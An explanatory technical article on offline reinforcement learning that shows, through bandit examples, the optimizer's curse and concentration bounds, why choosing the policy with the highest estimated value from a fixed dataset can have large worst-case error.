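# Why Naive Value-Based Offline Learning Has Large Worst-Case Error

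## The problem of choosing a policy from a fixed dataset

Offline reinforcement learning is the problem of choosing a rule for making decisions, called a policy, from a record of past decisions and their outcomes, without being able to try the policy out while choosing it. As in all reinforcement learning, decisions come in sequence, and each action brings some immediate reward and changes the situation for the next decision. Older work calls the offline version batch reinforcement learning. *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare, 2020) prefers the term "fixed-dataset policy optimization" because it describes the computation, which takes a dataset and returns a policy. The paper also explains why the most obvious method, which treats estimates from the data as accurate and picks the policy with the highest estimated value, can have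 large error in the worst case.

Hospitals, carmakers and online shops hold large logs of past decisions. Jamieson's *Lecture 3*, from a University of Washington course on statistical reinforcement learning, gives several reasons why they would not simply experiment instead of using these logs. A program that experiments with doses in intensive care could harm patients. Experiments with a robot arm use up time and hardware, and nobody can take back a bad decision in a financial market. Sometimes the environment that produced the data no longer exists.

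### States, actions and values

Treatment records make a good running example. In *Optimizing Loop Diuretic Treatment for Mortality Reduction in Patients With Acute Dyspnea*, Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025) studied 36,570 hospitalisations of adults who came in through the emergency department at Michigan Medicine and needed extra oxygen within a day. They wanted to determine on which days a patient should receive a loop diuretic, a drug that makes the body shed salt and water. They divided up to the first eight days of each stay into windows, nearly all 24 hours long.

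The *state* $s$ describes the situation at one step. Here it is the patient's condition on a given day, which Lee and colleagues reduced from 243 numbers in the health record to one of 60 types. The *action* $a$ is the decision-maker's choice, here to give or withhold the drug. The *reward* $r$ is a number that scores the result. It is zero on every day but the last, when it is +100 if the patient left hospital alive and −100 if the patient died. A *transition* is the move from one state to the next. It is random, since two patients of the same type on the same drug can fare differently the next day.

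A *Markov decision process* consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each state and action, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of arriving in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a distribution $\rho$ over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$, explained below. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the probabilities of what happens next depend only on the present state and action, not on how the patient got there. This assumption is hard to satisfy with only 60 categories, which is partly why Lee and colleagues included past treatments among the features from which they built the states.

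A *policy* $\pi$ assigns to each state an action, or a probability for each action. With 60 states and two actions, there are $2^{60}$ policies that never randomise, which is more than a billion billion, while the dataset contains tens of thousands of hospital stays.

The *value* of a policy is the total reward it can expect to collect from a given starting state, with later rewards counting for less:

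$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^{t} r_t \,\Big|\, s_0 = s\right].$$

The discount factor $\gamma$ lies between 0 and 1, and a reward $t$ steps away has weight $\gamma^t$. Lee and colleagues set $\gamma = 0.99$, so a reward eight days away keeps about 92% of its weight, and the policy with the highest value is roughly the one with the lowest mortality. A reward 69 steps away keeps about half its weight. Theorists usually rescale rewards to lie between 0 and 1, which puts every value between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$. Chen, Chi and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning*, call this upper limit the effective horizon because it measures how far ahead rewards still matter. For $\gamma = 0.99$ it is 100. Averaging $V^\pi(s)$ over the starting states gives a single number for the whole policy, $V^\pi(\rho)$.

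Values also obey a one-step relation, the Bellman equation, after the mathematician Richard Bellman:

$$V^{\pi}(s) = \mathbb{E}\left[r + \gamma V^{\pi}(s')\right].$$

The value of today's state is today's reward plus the discounted value of tomorrow's state. An error in one state's estimated value therefore affects the estimated value of every state from which the policy can reach it.

The *multi-armed bandit* is the special case of the process with a single state. Chen and colleagues picture a gambler in front of a row of slot machines, each with its own arm and an average payout $r(a)$ that the gambler does not know. There are no transitions to learn, a policy is a choice of machine, and the value of a single pull is that machine's average payout. All the uncertainty comes from noise in the payouts. This makes the bandit the easiest setting in which to follow an argument before adding transitions.

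### The dataset and its counts

The dataset is a list of $N$ records, each a tuple of state, action, reward and next state:

$$D = \{(s_i, a_i, r_i, s'_i)\}_{i=1}^{N}.$$

The *behaviour policy* is the policy that the people who made the recorded decisions were following, whether or not anyone wrote it down. In the Michigan records, it is the doctors' habits. For the mathematics, Buckman and colleagues assume that each record is an independent draw from a fixed distribution over states and actions. They admit this is a simplification, because real records come as whole trajectories, often from a policy that changed over time.

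Let $n(s,a)$ be the number of records in which action $a$ was chosen in state $s$. Most of the analysis below depends on these counts, which the person choosing a policy cannot control. A count can be small because the behaviour policy seldom picks that action in that state, or because the state is rare. A state may be rare because reaching it requires earlier actions that the behaviour policy hardly ever took.

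Lee and colleagues learned from 226,178 daily windows of the Michigan data, about 3,800 for each of the 60 states. If doctors gave the diuretic to one patient in two hundred in one of those states, the count for that action would be about 19. If they never gave it, the count would be zero, and ten more years of records from the same doctors would leave it at zero, because more data help only for the states and actions that the behaviour policy reaches.

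The counts shrink further when patients are described in more detail. Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimization of glucocorticoid administration in patients with sepsis using reinforcement learning*, studied steroid dosing in 3,070 intensive-care patients for at most seven days each. They described each patient-day by 17 clinical variables and allowed ten dose bands, in steps of 50 mg. Hardly any two patient-days can have matched on all 17 variables, so a neural network had to generalize from similar patients. They warn that a policy learned this way may select actions that are poorly represented in the data, and that the estimated values of those actions may then be too high. They also excluded patients with no record of steroid treatment, so the only evidence in this dataset about a policy of never giving steroids comes from the untreated days of patients who received them at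 some other time.

Where $n(s,a)$ is positive, averaging the records gives an estimate of the reward and of the transition probabilities. Where it is zero, there are no records to average, so the analyst needs a convention for the missing entry. Chen and colleagues treat every next state as equally likely. Buckman and colleagues leave the entry unspecified and prove results that hold for any valid reward and transition probabilities. Either way, the entry carries no information about the world. *Coverage* refers to how well the data represent the states and actions a policy would visit.

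### Suboptimality and what a guarantee promises

Write $\pi^*$ for the best policy in the true environment and $\hat\pi$ for the policy that a method picks from the data. The *suboptimality* of the choice is

$$\text{SubOpt} = V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V^{\hat\pi}(\rho).$$

Both values here are true values, meaning what the policies would earn if someone followed them. The person choosing a policy can't see either value, so a policy can look very good in the data and still have large suboptimality.

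The dataset is random, so the policy a method chooses from it and that policy's suboptimality are random too. No method can guarantee low suboptimality every time, because some datasets will be misleading by chance. A typical guarantee is therefore that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the suboptimality is at most $\varepsilon$. This probability is over the draw of the dataset. With $\delta = 0.05$, if the same process generated many datasets and the method chose a policy from each, the suboptimality would exceed $\varepsilon$ for at most 5% of them in the long run. The guarantee does not apply to individual patients, since a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best can still have a bad outcome for any one of them.

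Such guarantees are also *worst-case*, meaning they must hold in every environment that fits the assumptions, including the one where the method performs worst. A method with a weak guarantee may still do well on a particular problem, but its user has no assurance of that in advance, and in the offline setting the user must choose a policy before testing it.

### Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound

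To prove a guarantee of this kind one needs to know how far an average of $N$ observations can stray from the true mean. The standard tool is Hoeffding's inequality. If $X_1, \dots, X_N$ are independent draws from the same distribution, with mean $\mu$ and all lying between $a$ and $b$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$\left|\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i - \mu\right| \le (b-a)\sqrt{\frac{\log(2/\delta)}{2N}}.$$

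The error is at most the range of the observations times a factor inversely proportional to the square root of their number. The bound depends on the distribution only through its range. The logarithm is natural. For 100 rewards between 0 and 1 and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.136, so an observed average of 0.60 puts the true mean between about 0.46 and 0.74. Halving that margin takes 400 observations.

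The inequality applies to one average chosen before anyone looks at the data. Choosing a policy means comparing many averages and favouring some because of how they turned out, so the limits on all these averages must hold at once, not just separately.

The *union bound* supplies this. The probability that at least one of several events happens is no greater than the sum of their probabilities:

$$\Pr(E_1 \text{ or } \dots \text{ or } E_K) \le \Pr(E_1) + \dots + \Pr(E_K).$$

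If each of the $K$ averages breaks its limit with probability at most $\delta/K$, then the probability that any of them does is at most $\delta$, whether or not the failures are independent. As Jamieson says in the lecture, this means replacing $\log(2/\delta)$ with $\log(2K/\delta)$ in Hoeffding's inequality.

The union bound widens the margins only modestly. Sixty states and two actions make 120 state-action pairs, and requiring all 120 limits to hold simultaneously increases the margin for a pair with 100 records from 0.136 to 0.206. However, the union bound cannot make up for missing records. The margin for a pair with a single record is 2.06, about twice the whole range of the reward, so one record establishes almost nothing at this level of confidence.

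The *supremum* of a set of numbers is the smallest number that no member exceeds, and the *infimum* is the largest number that no member falls below. For a finite set, these are the largest and smallest members. If the data determine the values of three policies to within 0.05, 0.1 and 0.9, the supremum of these margins is 0.9 and the infimum is 0.05. Adding a thousand well-measured policies would leave the supremum at 0.9, because one badly measured policy is enough to make it large. Similarly, one well-measured policy is enough to make the infimum small.

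### How online learning corrects a high estimate

In *online* reinforcement learning, the learner acts, observes the result and uses it to choose the next action. If it overestimates an action's value, it tends to take that action again and collect data that corrects the estimate. Suppose one of the gambler's slot machines pays badly on average but paid out well the first time. The gambler overestimates the machine's value and plays it again. With more pulls, the observed average falls towards the true one, and another machine soon looks better.

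An estimate that is too low has no such remedy. The gambler avoids the machine, collects nothing further from it and may never learn that it was the best in the row. Online methods therefore go out of their way to try what they know little about. The upper confidence bound algorithm, which goes back to work by Lai and Robbins in 1985, adds a bonus to each machine's average and plays the machine with the highest total. In the version that Chen and colleagues analyse, for $T$ rounds of play, the bonus for a machine with $n(a)$ pulls so far is

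$$\sqrt{\frac{2\log(T^2/\delta)}{n(a)}}.$$

A machine with few pulls has a large bonus and soon gets its turn. As the pulls accumulate the bonus falls, and once it has dropped below half the gap $\Delta$ between that machine's true average and the best one's, the machine will very probably lose the comparison. Chen and colleagues turn this into a limit on the expected number of pulls wasted on an inferior machine:

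$$\frac{8\log(T^2/\delta)}{\Delta^2} + 2.$$

With a gap of 0.5, 10,000 rounds and $\delta = 0.05$, that is fewer than 700 pulls. The mistake lowers the gambler's reward only temporarily.

In the offline setting, the machine that paid well on its one recorded pull still has a high average, and a method that chooses by average payout will still prefer it. But the dataset is fixed, so no second pull follows, and the first new evidence about the machine arrives only when somebody is already playing it for real.

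## Choosing the policy with the highest estimated value

In a bandit, the analyst can choose by average payout alone. With many states, the analyst also has to estimate the transitions and use them to plan ahead. The *plug-in method* does this most directly, by treating the estimates as the true environment and returning the policy that would be best under them. Buckman and colleagues call this method naive, and others call it certainty equivalence.

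### The plug-in method step by step

The first step is to average the records for every state-action pair that has any:

$$\hat r(s,a) = \frac{1}{n(s,a)} \sum_{i:\, s_i = s,\, a_i = a} r_i, \qquad \hat P(s' \mid s,a) = \frac{n(s,a,s')}{n(s,a)}.$$

Here $n(s,a,s')$ is the number of times action $a$ in state $s$ led to state $s'$. If doctors gave the diuretic 200 times in some state, and the patient was in state $s'$ the next day in 30 of those cases, the estimated transition probability is 0.15. Together $\hat r$ and $\hat P$ form the *empirical model*, a Markov decision process with the same states, actions and discount factor as the real one.

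The second step is to find the best policy in this model. Nobody has to go through all $2^{60}$ policies to do so, because the Bellman equation breaks the search into separate choices for each state. *Policy iteration* starts from any policy $\pi$ and computes its value in the model by solving

$$\hat V^{\pi}(s) = \hat r(s,\pi(s)) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,\pi(s))\, \hat V^{\pi}(s').$$

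For 60 states these are 60 linear equations in 60 unknowns. It then switches each state to the action with the highest estimated reward plus discounted future value, and repeats both operations until no state switches. *Value iteration* skips the linear equations and applies one update over and over:

$$\hat V(s) \leftarrow \max_a \Big[\hat r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} \hat P(s' \mid s,a)\, \hat V(s')\Big].$$

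Each sweep through the states multiplies the largest remaining error by at most $\gamma$. With $\gamma = 0.99$, reducing the error a hundredfold takes at most 459 sweeps.

The third step is to return the winner, $\hat\pi = \arg\max_\pi \hat V^\pi(\rho)$.

The planning is exact, so any loss comes from the difference between the empirical model and the world. Suppose that in one of the Michigan states, nine in ten untreated patients survived, which gives withholding the drug a value of about 80 on the scale from −100 to +100. Only one patient in that state received the drug, and that patient left hospital alive the same day. The empirical model therefore gives the drug a survival rate of 100% and a value of 100, so the plug-in policy treats everyone in that state.

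Planning also carries the error back to earlier decisions, because the inflated value raises the estimated value of every action that leads to this state. The policy may therefore change the treatment on earlier days to bring patients there. Jamieson calls this the exploitation trap, in which the policy goes through a rarely visited state to collect a reward that exists only in the estimates.

### State-action pairs with no records

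For a pair with no records, the plug-in method uses an entry the analyst made up. In their experiments on a small grid, Buckman and colleagues drew each missing reward at random between 0 and 1. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021) sets the average of an untried arm to 0.

When rewards range from 0 to 1, an untried arm's estimate of zero is the lowest possible value, so the plug-in method will rarely choose that arm. If the analyst had instead recorded losses, as rewards between −1 and 0, zero would be the highest possible value, and the method would choose an untried arm over any arm that had ever produced a loss. The choice of policy therefore depends on which scale the analyst used, even though both describe the same problem.

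### Q-learning on a frozen replay buffer

Many reinforcement learning programs never build an explicit model. *Q-learning* keeps a table of numbers $Q(s,a)$, each an estimate of the value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and acting as well as possible afterwards. Each transition it processes moves one entry a fraction $\alpha$ of the way towards a new target:

$$Q(s,a) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a) + \alpha\Big(r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a')\Big).$$

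The program usually draws these transitions at random from a *replay buffer*, a store of past experience. In online learning, new transitions keep entering the buffer. In offline learning, the buffer is a fixed dataset, and a random draw for the pair $(s,a)$ produces the next state $s'$ with probability $n(s,a,s')/n(s,a)$. The average target is therefore exactly the value-iteration update in the empirical model. *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration* (Fujimoto, Meger and Precup, 2018) proved that the table converges to the optimal values of that model.

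A pair with no records never receives an update, so its entry keeps its initial value. In online learning, programmers sometimes set the whole table to high initial values so that the learner tries everything at least once. With a fixed buffer, this is harmful because the untried actions keep their high values permanently.

The deep Q-network, or DQN, replaces the table with a neural network. Buckman and colleagues count it as a plug-in method when the buffer is fixed. The network fills in missing pairs by generalising from similar ones, but Fujimoto and colleagues warn that the result can be arbitrarily bad if there is too little data nearby. Giving more weight to records that resemble the new policy's choices does not solve this problem because, as *Frictional Q-Learning* (2025) points out, reweighting cannot reconstruct a pair that is absent from the data.

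### A bandit with 1,000 arms

Buckman and colleagues show how badly the method can do even without transitions, a neural network or missing entries. Their example is a bandit with 1,000 arms, where each pull gives a reward of 1 or 0. The first arm gives a reward of 1 with probability 0.99, and the dataset contains 10,000 pulls of it. The other 999 arms each give a reward of 1 with probability 0.01, and the dataset contains one pull of each.

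The right choice is obvious to anyone who looks at the counts. The plug-in method looks only at the averages. A bad arm's average is 1 if its single pull paid and 0 if it did not. For the first arm to match an average of 1, every one of its 10,000 pulls must have paid, and the probability of that is

$$0.99^{10{,}000} \approx 2 \times 10^{-44}.$$

So the first arm's average is practically certain to be below 1, and a single lucky pull among the 999 others is enough to beat it. The probability that none of them was lucky is

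$$0.99^{999} \approx 4 \times 10^{-5}.$$

The method therefore picks a bad arm in about 99.996% of datasets. Typically about ten bad arms have a perfect average, and it doesn't matter which one the method picks. The gambler expects a payout of 1 on each pull and gets 0.01 on average. The suboptimality is $0.99 - 0.01 = 0.98$, the largest possible in this bandit.

Ten million more pulls of the first arm would not help, since its average is already accurate to about a tenth of a percentage point. One more pull of each bad arm would help a great deal. A bad arm would then need two lucky pulls to keep a perfect average, which happens with probability 0.0001, and the chance that at least one of the 999 does so is about 9.5%. With a third pull of each, that chance falls to 0.1%. The method therefore needs data on arms that nobody would want to play in order to rule them out. A lower confidence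 bound rule, which subtracts a margin for uncertainty from each average, would pick the first arm from the original data.

### The optimizer's curse

Each average in this bandit is an *unbiased* estimate, meaning that its average over many repetitions of the data collection equals the true value. For example, a bad arm's estimate is 1 in one dataset out of a hundred and 0 in the others, which averages to the true 0.01. Taking the maximum of these estimates introduces the bias.

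James Smith and Robert Winkler named this effect the *optimizer's curse* in a 2006 article on decision analysis. Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, gives a short proof. Let $v_i$ be the true value of option $i$ and $\hat v_i$ an unbiased estimate of it. Let $\hat\imath$ be the option with the highest estimate and $i^*$ the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{\hat\imath} - v_{\hat\imath} \;\ge\; \hat v_{\hat\imath} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*}.$$

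The first inequality holds because no option is truly better than $i^*$, and the second because no option has a higher estimate than $\hat\imath$. The right-hand side is the estimation error for $i^*$, which averages zero because the choice of $i^*$ does not depend on the data. The left-hand side is the amount by which the chosen option is overestimated, so its average must be zero or more.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020), in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?*, describe the cause as a spurious correlation. The choice and the errors both depend on the same dataset, so the gambler tends to choose an arm whose error is large and positive. An estimate of the chosen arm's value from a second, independent dataset would be unbiased. But it would come after the choice, and the offline setting has no second dataset unless the analyst sets some of the records aside beforehand.

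The size of the effect depends on the number of options. Suppose there are $n$ options whose true values are all zero, and whose estimates have independent errors drawn from the standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest estimate is below $x$ only if all $n$ of them are, which has probability $\Phi(x)^n$, where $\Phi(x)$ is the probability that a single one is. Differentiating gives the density of the maximum, and its mean is

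$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_i \hat v_i\big] = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} x \, n\, \Phi(x)^{n-1} \varphi(x)\, dx,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density. For different numbers of options, this comes to:

| Number of options | Average overestimation of the chosen one, in standard deviations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.56 |
| 3 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 1.03 |
| 10 | 1.54 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 |

With 1,000 options, then, the winner looks more than three standard deviations better than it is, although every single estimate is right on average.

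In the extreme case, where all the options are equally good, the average disappointment is 0.85. Smith and Winkler also considered three options with true values $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$. When $\Delta$ equals one standard deviation of the estimates, the decision-maker picks the best option 73% of the time and the average disappointment falls to 0.54. Their 2006 article had reported 0.22 instead of 0.54. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) attributes the mistake to their simulation and notes that disappointment shrinks considerably more slowly as $\Delta$ grows than they had first reported.

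A disappointing choice can still be optimal, however. If all 1,000 options are worth zero, the decision-maker is disappointed by 3.24 standard deviations, but no other choice would have been better. *The optimizer's curse* (2026), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, makes the same distinction, noting that the decisions may be perfectly good even though the forecast of how well they will turn out is wrong.

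The curse causes large losses when some arms have much less data than others. Jin and colleagues study a bandit with normally distributed rewards, in which an arm's average has a standard deviation of $1/\sqrt{n(a)}$. Suppose 999 arms are worth 0 and have one pull each, and one arm is worth 2 and has 10,000 pulls. The good arm's estimate will be very close to 2. The highest estimate among the other 999 will be around 3.24, and the chance that all of them stay below 2 is about one in ten billion. The method therefore picks an arm worth 0 nearly every time and loses the full 2. This happens because the arms with one pull have errors a hundred times as large as the good arm's, and only the largest positive error affects the choice.

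Offline learning also differs here from the more familiar problem of picking the best of several statistical models. For that problem, *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) proves that the winner's average score is too high in expectation, even when the candidates' errors are correlated. It also proves that the gap between that score and the best candidate's true mean shrinks towards zero as observations accumulate. This result assumes that each observation scores every candidate. In offline learning, a record of one slot machine contains no information about the others, so adding more data may not close the gap.

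### From arms to policies

The method also fails on bandits less extreme than the one used by Buckman and colleagues, who concede that its enormous number of arms and lopsided data may look contrived. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* describes a case in which the best arm always gives a reward of 0.5 and supplies most of the data, while the inferior arms give 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. If an inferior arm has only one record and that record is a 1, its estimated value is higher than the best arm's. The paper proves that for every dataset size from 500 upwards, there is some bandit in which the best arm makes up over 90% of the expected data and the average loss is at least 0.29.

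As for the number of arms, Buckman and colleagues answer that ordinary problems with many states have far more than 1,000 options. Choosing an arm in a bandit corresponds to choosing a whole policy, and the number of policies grows exponentially with the number of states. Their test environment is a grid of 8 by 8 squares with four possible moves on each. A policy that never randomises picks one move per square, so there are

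$$4^{64} \approx 3.4 \times 10^{38}$$

such policies, while the dataset in one of their experiments had 2,000 transitions.

The analogy with arms is inexact because policies overlap. Two policies that differ on one square share the estimates for the other 63, and each record is informative about every policy that makes the recorded move on that square. The grid has only 256 state-action pairs to estimate. Smith and Winkler noted that positively correlated errors reduce the expected disappointment, so it must be smaller when choosing among $4^{64}$ policies than among $4^{64}$ separate arms.

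A simplified version of the grid shows how much is left. Suppose the four moves on each square are truly equivalent, the transitions are known, and each estimated reward has an independent normal error with standard deviation $\sigma$. The best policy in the empirical model takes the highest of four estimates on every square, and by the table above that estimate is too high by $1.03\sigma$ on average. The errors add up over time, so with $\gamma = 0.99$ the policy's value is too high by

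$$\frac{1.03\,\sigma}{1-\gamma} = 103\,\sigma.$$

A policy fixed in advance that spends equal time on all 64 squares has an unbiased value estimate with a standard deviation of $12.5\sigma$. The chosen policy is therefore overestimated by about 8.2 of these standard deviations. The figure would be about 13 if the errors for all $4^{64}$ policies were independent, and it was 3.24 for the bandit with 1,000 arms. The overlap between policies reduces the overestimation but leaves it much worse than in the bandit. The blog post describes the same accumulation in a decision tree with a choice between two options at many separate points. Picking the option that looks better at each point is sensible, but adding up the estimates of the chosen options overstates the value of the whole tree.

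In this simplified grid the overestimation again does no harm, because all the moves are equally good and equally well measured. Real datasets tend to be lopsided, since they often come from a few similar policies, such as those of experts. Suppose the grid data came from an expert who visits every square but always makes the same move on a given square. Then 192 of the 256 pairs have no records, and of the $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ policies the data cover only the expert's own. If the analyst fills in the missing rewards at random between 0 and 1, as Buckman and colleagues did, and the true reward for the expert's move is 0.9, then at least one of the three filled-in rewards on a square exceeds 0.9 with probability $1 - 0.9^3 \approx 0.27$. Based on immediate reward alone, the plug-in policy would differ from the expert's on about 17 of the 64 squares, each time using a move that has no records.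 Because the method combines all of these overestimates in a single policy, a guarantee for it has to allow for the most overestimated policy.

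## Bounding the loss and finding the supremum

Buckman and colleagues derive their guarantee for the plug-in method from a more general result about choosing by an estimate. That result involves no probability and nothing specific to reinforcement learning, and its proof takes a few lines.

### A bound for any choice made from estimates

Let $\mathcal X$ be a set of options and $f(x)$ the true value of option $x$. A *proxy* $\hat f(x)$ is any number that the decision-maker uses in place of the true value. Write $x^*$ for the option with the highest true value and $\hat x$ for the option with the highest proxy, which is the one the decision-maker picks. Then

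$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x) \;\le\; \inf_{x}\Big([f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)]\Big) + \sup_{x}\Big(\hat f(x) - f(x)\Big).$$

To prove this, we split the loss into two gaps. The first, $f(x^*) - \hat f(\hat x)$, is the highest true value minus the highest proxy value. The second, $\hat f(\hat x) - f(\hat x)$, is the overestimation of the chosen option. Their sum is the loss, $f(x^*) - f(\hat x)$, because the $\hat f(\hat x)$ terms cancel.

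No option has a higher proxy than $\hat x$, so putting another option's proxy into the first gap cannot make it smaller:

$$f(x^*) - \hat f(\hat x) \;\le\; f(x^*) - \hat f(x) \quad \text{for every option } x.$$

The first gap is therefore at most the infimum of the right-hand side over all options. The second gap is at most the largest overestimation of any option, which is the supremum term. Adding these two limits gives the bound. Adding and subtracting $f(x)$ inside the infimum then splits the expression there into how much worse $x$ is than the best option and how far the proxy underestimates $x$.

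An error's effect on the two terms depends on whether it is an overestimate or an underestimate. Suppose three policies A, B and C have true values 0.9, 0.85 and 0.4. The table shows what happens when some estimates are wrong and the rest are exact.

| Error | Estimates of A, B, C | Choice | True loss | Infimum term | Supremum term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A too low by 0.55 | 0.35, 0.85, 0.40 | B | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0 |
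| A and B too low by 0.55 | 0.35, 0.30, 0.40 | C | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| C too high by 0.55 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.95 | C | 0.50 | −0.05 | 0.55 |
| C too high by 0.40 | 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 | A | 0 | 0 | 0.40 |

Underestimating the best policy causes almost no loss as long as another good policy has an accurate estimate, so underestimates do serious damage only when they affect every good policy. A single overestimate of a bad policy can do the same damage. A method trained purely for accurate prediction gives an error of 0.55 the same weight in either direction, so it offers no special protection against the more dangerous overestimates.

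In the last row, the bound is 0.40 but the true loss is zero. This gap comes entirely from the supremum. The expression $f(x^*) - \hat f(x)$ is smallest at $\hat x$, the option with the highest proxy value, so the infimum term always equals $f(x^*) - \hat f(\hat x)$. Adding the overestimation of $\hat x$ gives exactly the loss. The bound therefore exceeds the loss by the difference between the largest overestimation of any option and the overestimation of the chosen one. In the last row, C is the most overestimated policy, but its estimate is still too low for it to be chosen.

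Buckman and colleagues describe the bound as tight, meaning that the loss equals the bound in at least one case, so no valid bound can be lower in every case. Their example has two options, with $f(0) = 0$, $f(1) = 1$ and $\hat f(0) = \hat f(1) = 1$. The infimum term is 0 and the supremum term is 1, so the bound is 1. The two options tie for the highest proxy value. The published proof breaks the tie in favour of option 1, but this is a slip, because the loss would then be 0. The loss is 1 only if the tie goes to option 0. The example also works without a tie. If $\hat f(0)$ is 1.1, the decision-maker must choose option 0, the two terms are −0.1 and 1.1, and the bound and the loss are both 1.

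### The bound for the plug-in method

To apply this to a fixed dataset, let the options be policies, the true values $V^\pi(\rho)$ and the proxies the plug-in estimates $\hat V^\pi(\rho)$. The loss is then the suboptimality of the chosen policy. The analyst does not know the estimation errors, so the bound needs a limit on them that depends only on the data. This limit is the *value uncertainty* $\mu^\pi(\rho)$. With probability at least $1-\delta$ it satisfies

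$$\big|\hat V^\pi(\rho) - V^\pi(\rho)\big| \le \mu^\pi(\rho) \quad \text{for every policy } \pi \text{ at once.}$$

Where this limit holds, $\mu^\pi(\rho)$ can replace both the underestimation in the infimum and the overestimation in the supremum. With probability at least $1-\delta$, therefore,

$$\text{SubOpt} \le \inf_{\pi}\Big(V^{\pi^*}(\rho) - V^{\pi}(\rho) + \mu^{\pi}(\rho)\Big) + \sup_{\pi}\, \mu^{\pi}(\rho).$$

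Buckman and colleagues prove this guarantee for the plug-in method. The infimum term is at most the value uncertainty of the best policy, and it can be much smaller. Suppose values run from 0 to 100 and the data determine the best policy's value only to within 20. If another policy is worth 3 less and the data determine its value to within 2, the infimum term is at most 3 + 2 = 5. A dataset that includes demonstrations by a competent expert will usually make this term small.

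Replacing errors with limits on their size makes the bound looser, because it discards their signs. If every estimate were too high by 2, the plug-in method would still choose the best policy. The general bound would be $-2 + 2 = 0$, but with a value uncertainty of 2 for every policy, the plug-in bound is $2 + 2 = 4$.

### Why some policies are so uncertain

The supremum runs over policies, and it is large when some of them pass through state-action pairs that the data lack. A missing pair matters only to the extent that a policy can reach it. Suppose the analyst knows everything about the environment except the outcome of one action in one state. If a policy first takes that action at a random time $T$, its value estimate is wrong by at most

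$$\frac{\mathbb E[\gamma^{T}]}{1-\gamma},$$

where a run that never takes the action contributes zero to the average. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and rewards between 0 and 1, a policy that takes the unrecorded action immediately can have an error of up to 100, which is the whole range of possible values. A policy that ever takes it in only one run out of a hundred has an error of at most 1, and a policy that never takes it has none.

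On the grid of 64 squares with four moves each, a quarter of all deterministic policies, about $8.5 \times 10^{37}$, use any given move on any given square. If the data contain no record of one move on the starting square, the value of every policy that uses it there is uncertain by up to 100. The estimated value of the expert policy that supplied the data can still be very accurate. Buckman and colleagues therefore bound the error of each policy separately. Earlier results for the plug-in method used the largest error anywhere in the environment, which makes the bound useless for every policy if even one pair of square and move has no records.

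It may seem that the supremum is large simply because there are so many policies. Supervised learning, in which a program learns to label examples, shows otherwise. Jiang and Xie (2025), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces*, describe the usual method there, which is to choose the classifier with the fewest errors on the training data. Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound limit the error in all the estimated error rates at once. For $4^{64}$ classifiers, as many as there are policies on the grid, 100,000 labelled examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the limit is

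$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2 \cdot 4^{64}/0.05)}{2 \cdot 100{,}000}} \approx 0.02.$$

Choosing the classifier that performs best on the data is fairly safe, even with many to choose from, because every labelled example tests all of them, whereas a record in an offline dataset tests only some of the policies.

Even in reinforcement learning the number of policies need not enter the bound. *Near-Optimal Provable Uniform Convergence in Offline Policy Evaluation for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) limits the errors of all policies at once by applying probability inequalities only to quantities that do not depend on the policy, such as the estimated transitions. Taking the supremum afterwards does not lower the probability that the limits hold. The resulting limit shrinks roughly in proportion to

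$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\, d_m}},$$

where $n$ is the number of recorded episodes and $d_m$ is the smallest probability with which the data cover any state-action pair. If the behaviour policy reaches some pair in only one episode out of 10,000, then 10,000 episodes count for about as much as one. If it never reaches the pair, this limit gives no guarantee at all.

Theorists express the same requirement as a ratio. Let $d^\pi(s,a)$ be the share of its time that policy $\pi$ spends on a pair, and $d^D(s,a)$ the probability that a record in the dataset is for that pair. All-policy coverage requires

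$$\max_{\pi}\max_{s,a} \frac{d^\pi(s,a)}{d^D(s,a)}$$

to be finite and preferably small. Single-policy coverage requires this only of one good policy, usually $\pi^*$. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* writes $C^\star$ for the ratio of the best policy and notes that $C^\star = 1$ corresponds to data collected entirely by an expert. Chen and colleagues apply the same coefficient to bandits, where it is one divided by the probability that a record comes from the best arm. All-policy coverage is what keeps the supremum term small, whereas single-policy coverage is enough for the infimum term.

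### The bound on the 1,000-arm bandit

The bandit with 10,000 pulls of a good arm and one pull of each of 999 bad arms has nearly ideal single-policy coverage. The good arm accounts for 10,000 of the 10,999 records, so $C^\star$ is about 1.1. The all-policy ratio is 10,999, because each bad arm has only one record.

Hoeffding's inequality with a union bound over the 1,000 arms gives the value uncertainties. With $\delta = 0.05$, the margin for an arm with $n$ pulls is

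$$\sqrt{\frac{\log(2 \cdot 1{,}000/0.05)}{2n}}.$$

The margin is about 0.023 for the good arm. For a bad arm it would be 2.3, but rewards lie between 0 and 1, so no average can be wrong by more than 1 and the margin is capped at 1. The infimum term is 0.023, because the good arm is both the best choice and accurately measured. The supremum term is 1, so the bound is about 1.02. The true loss in nearly every dataset is 0.98.

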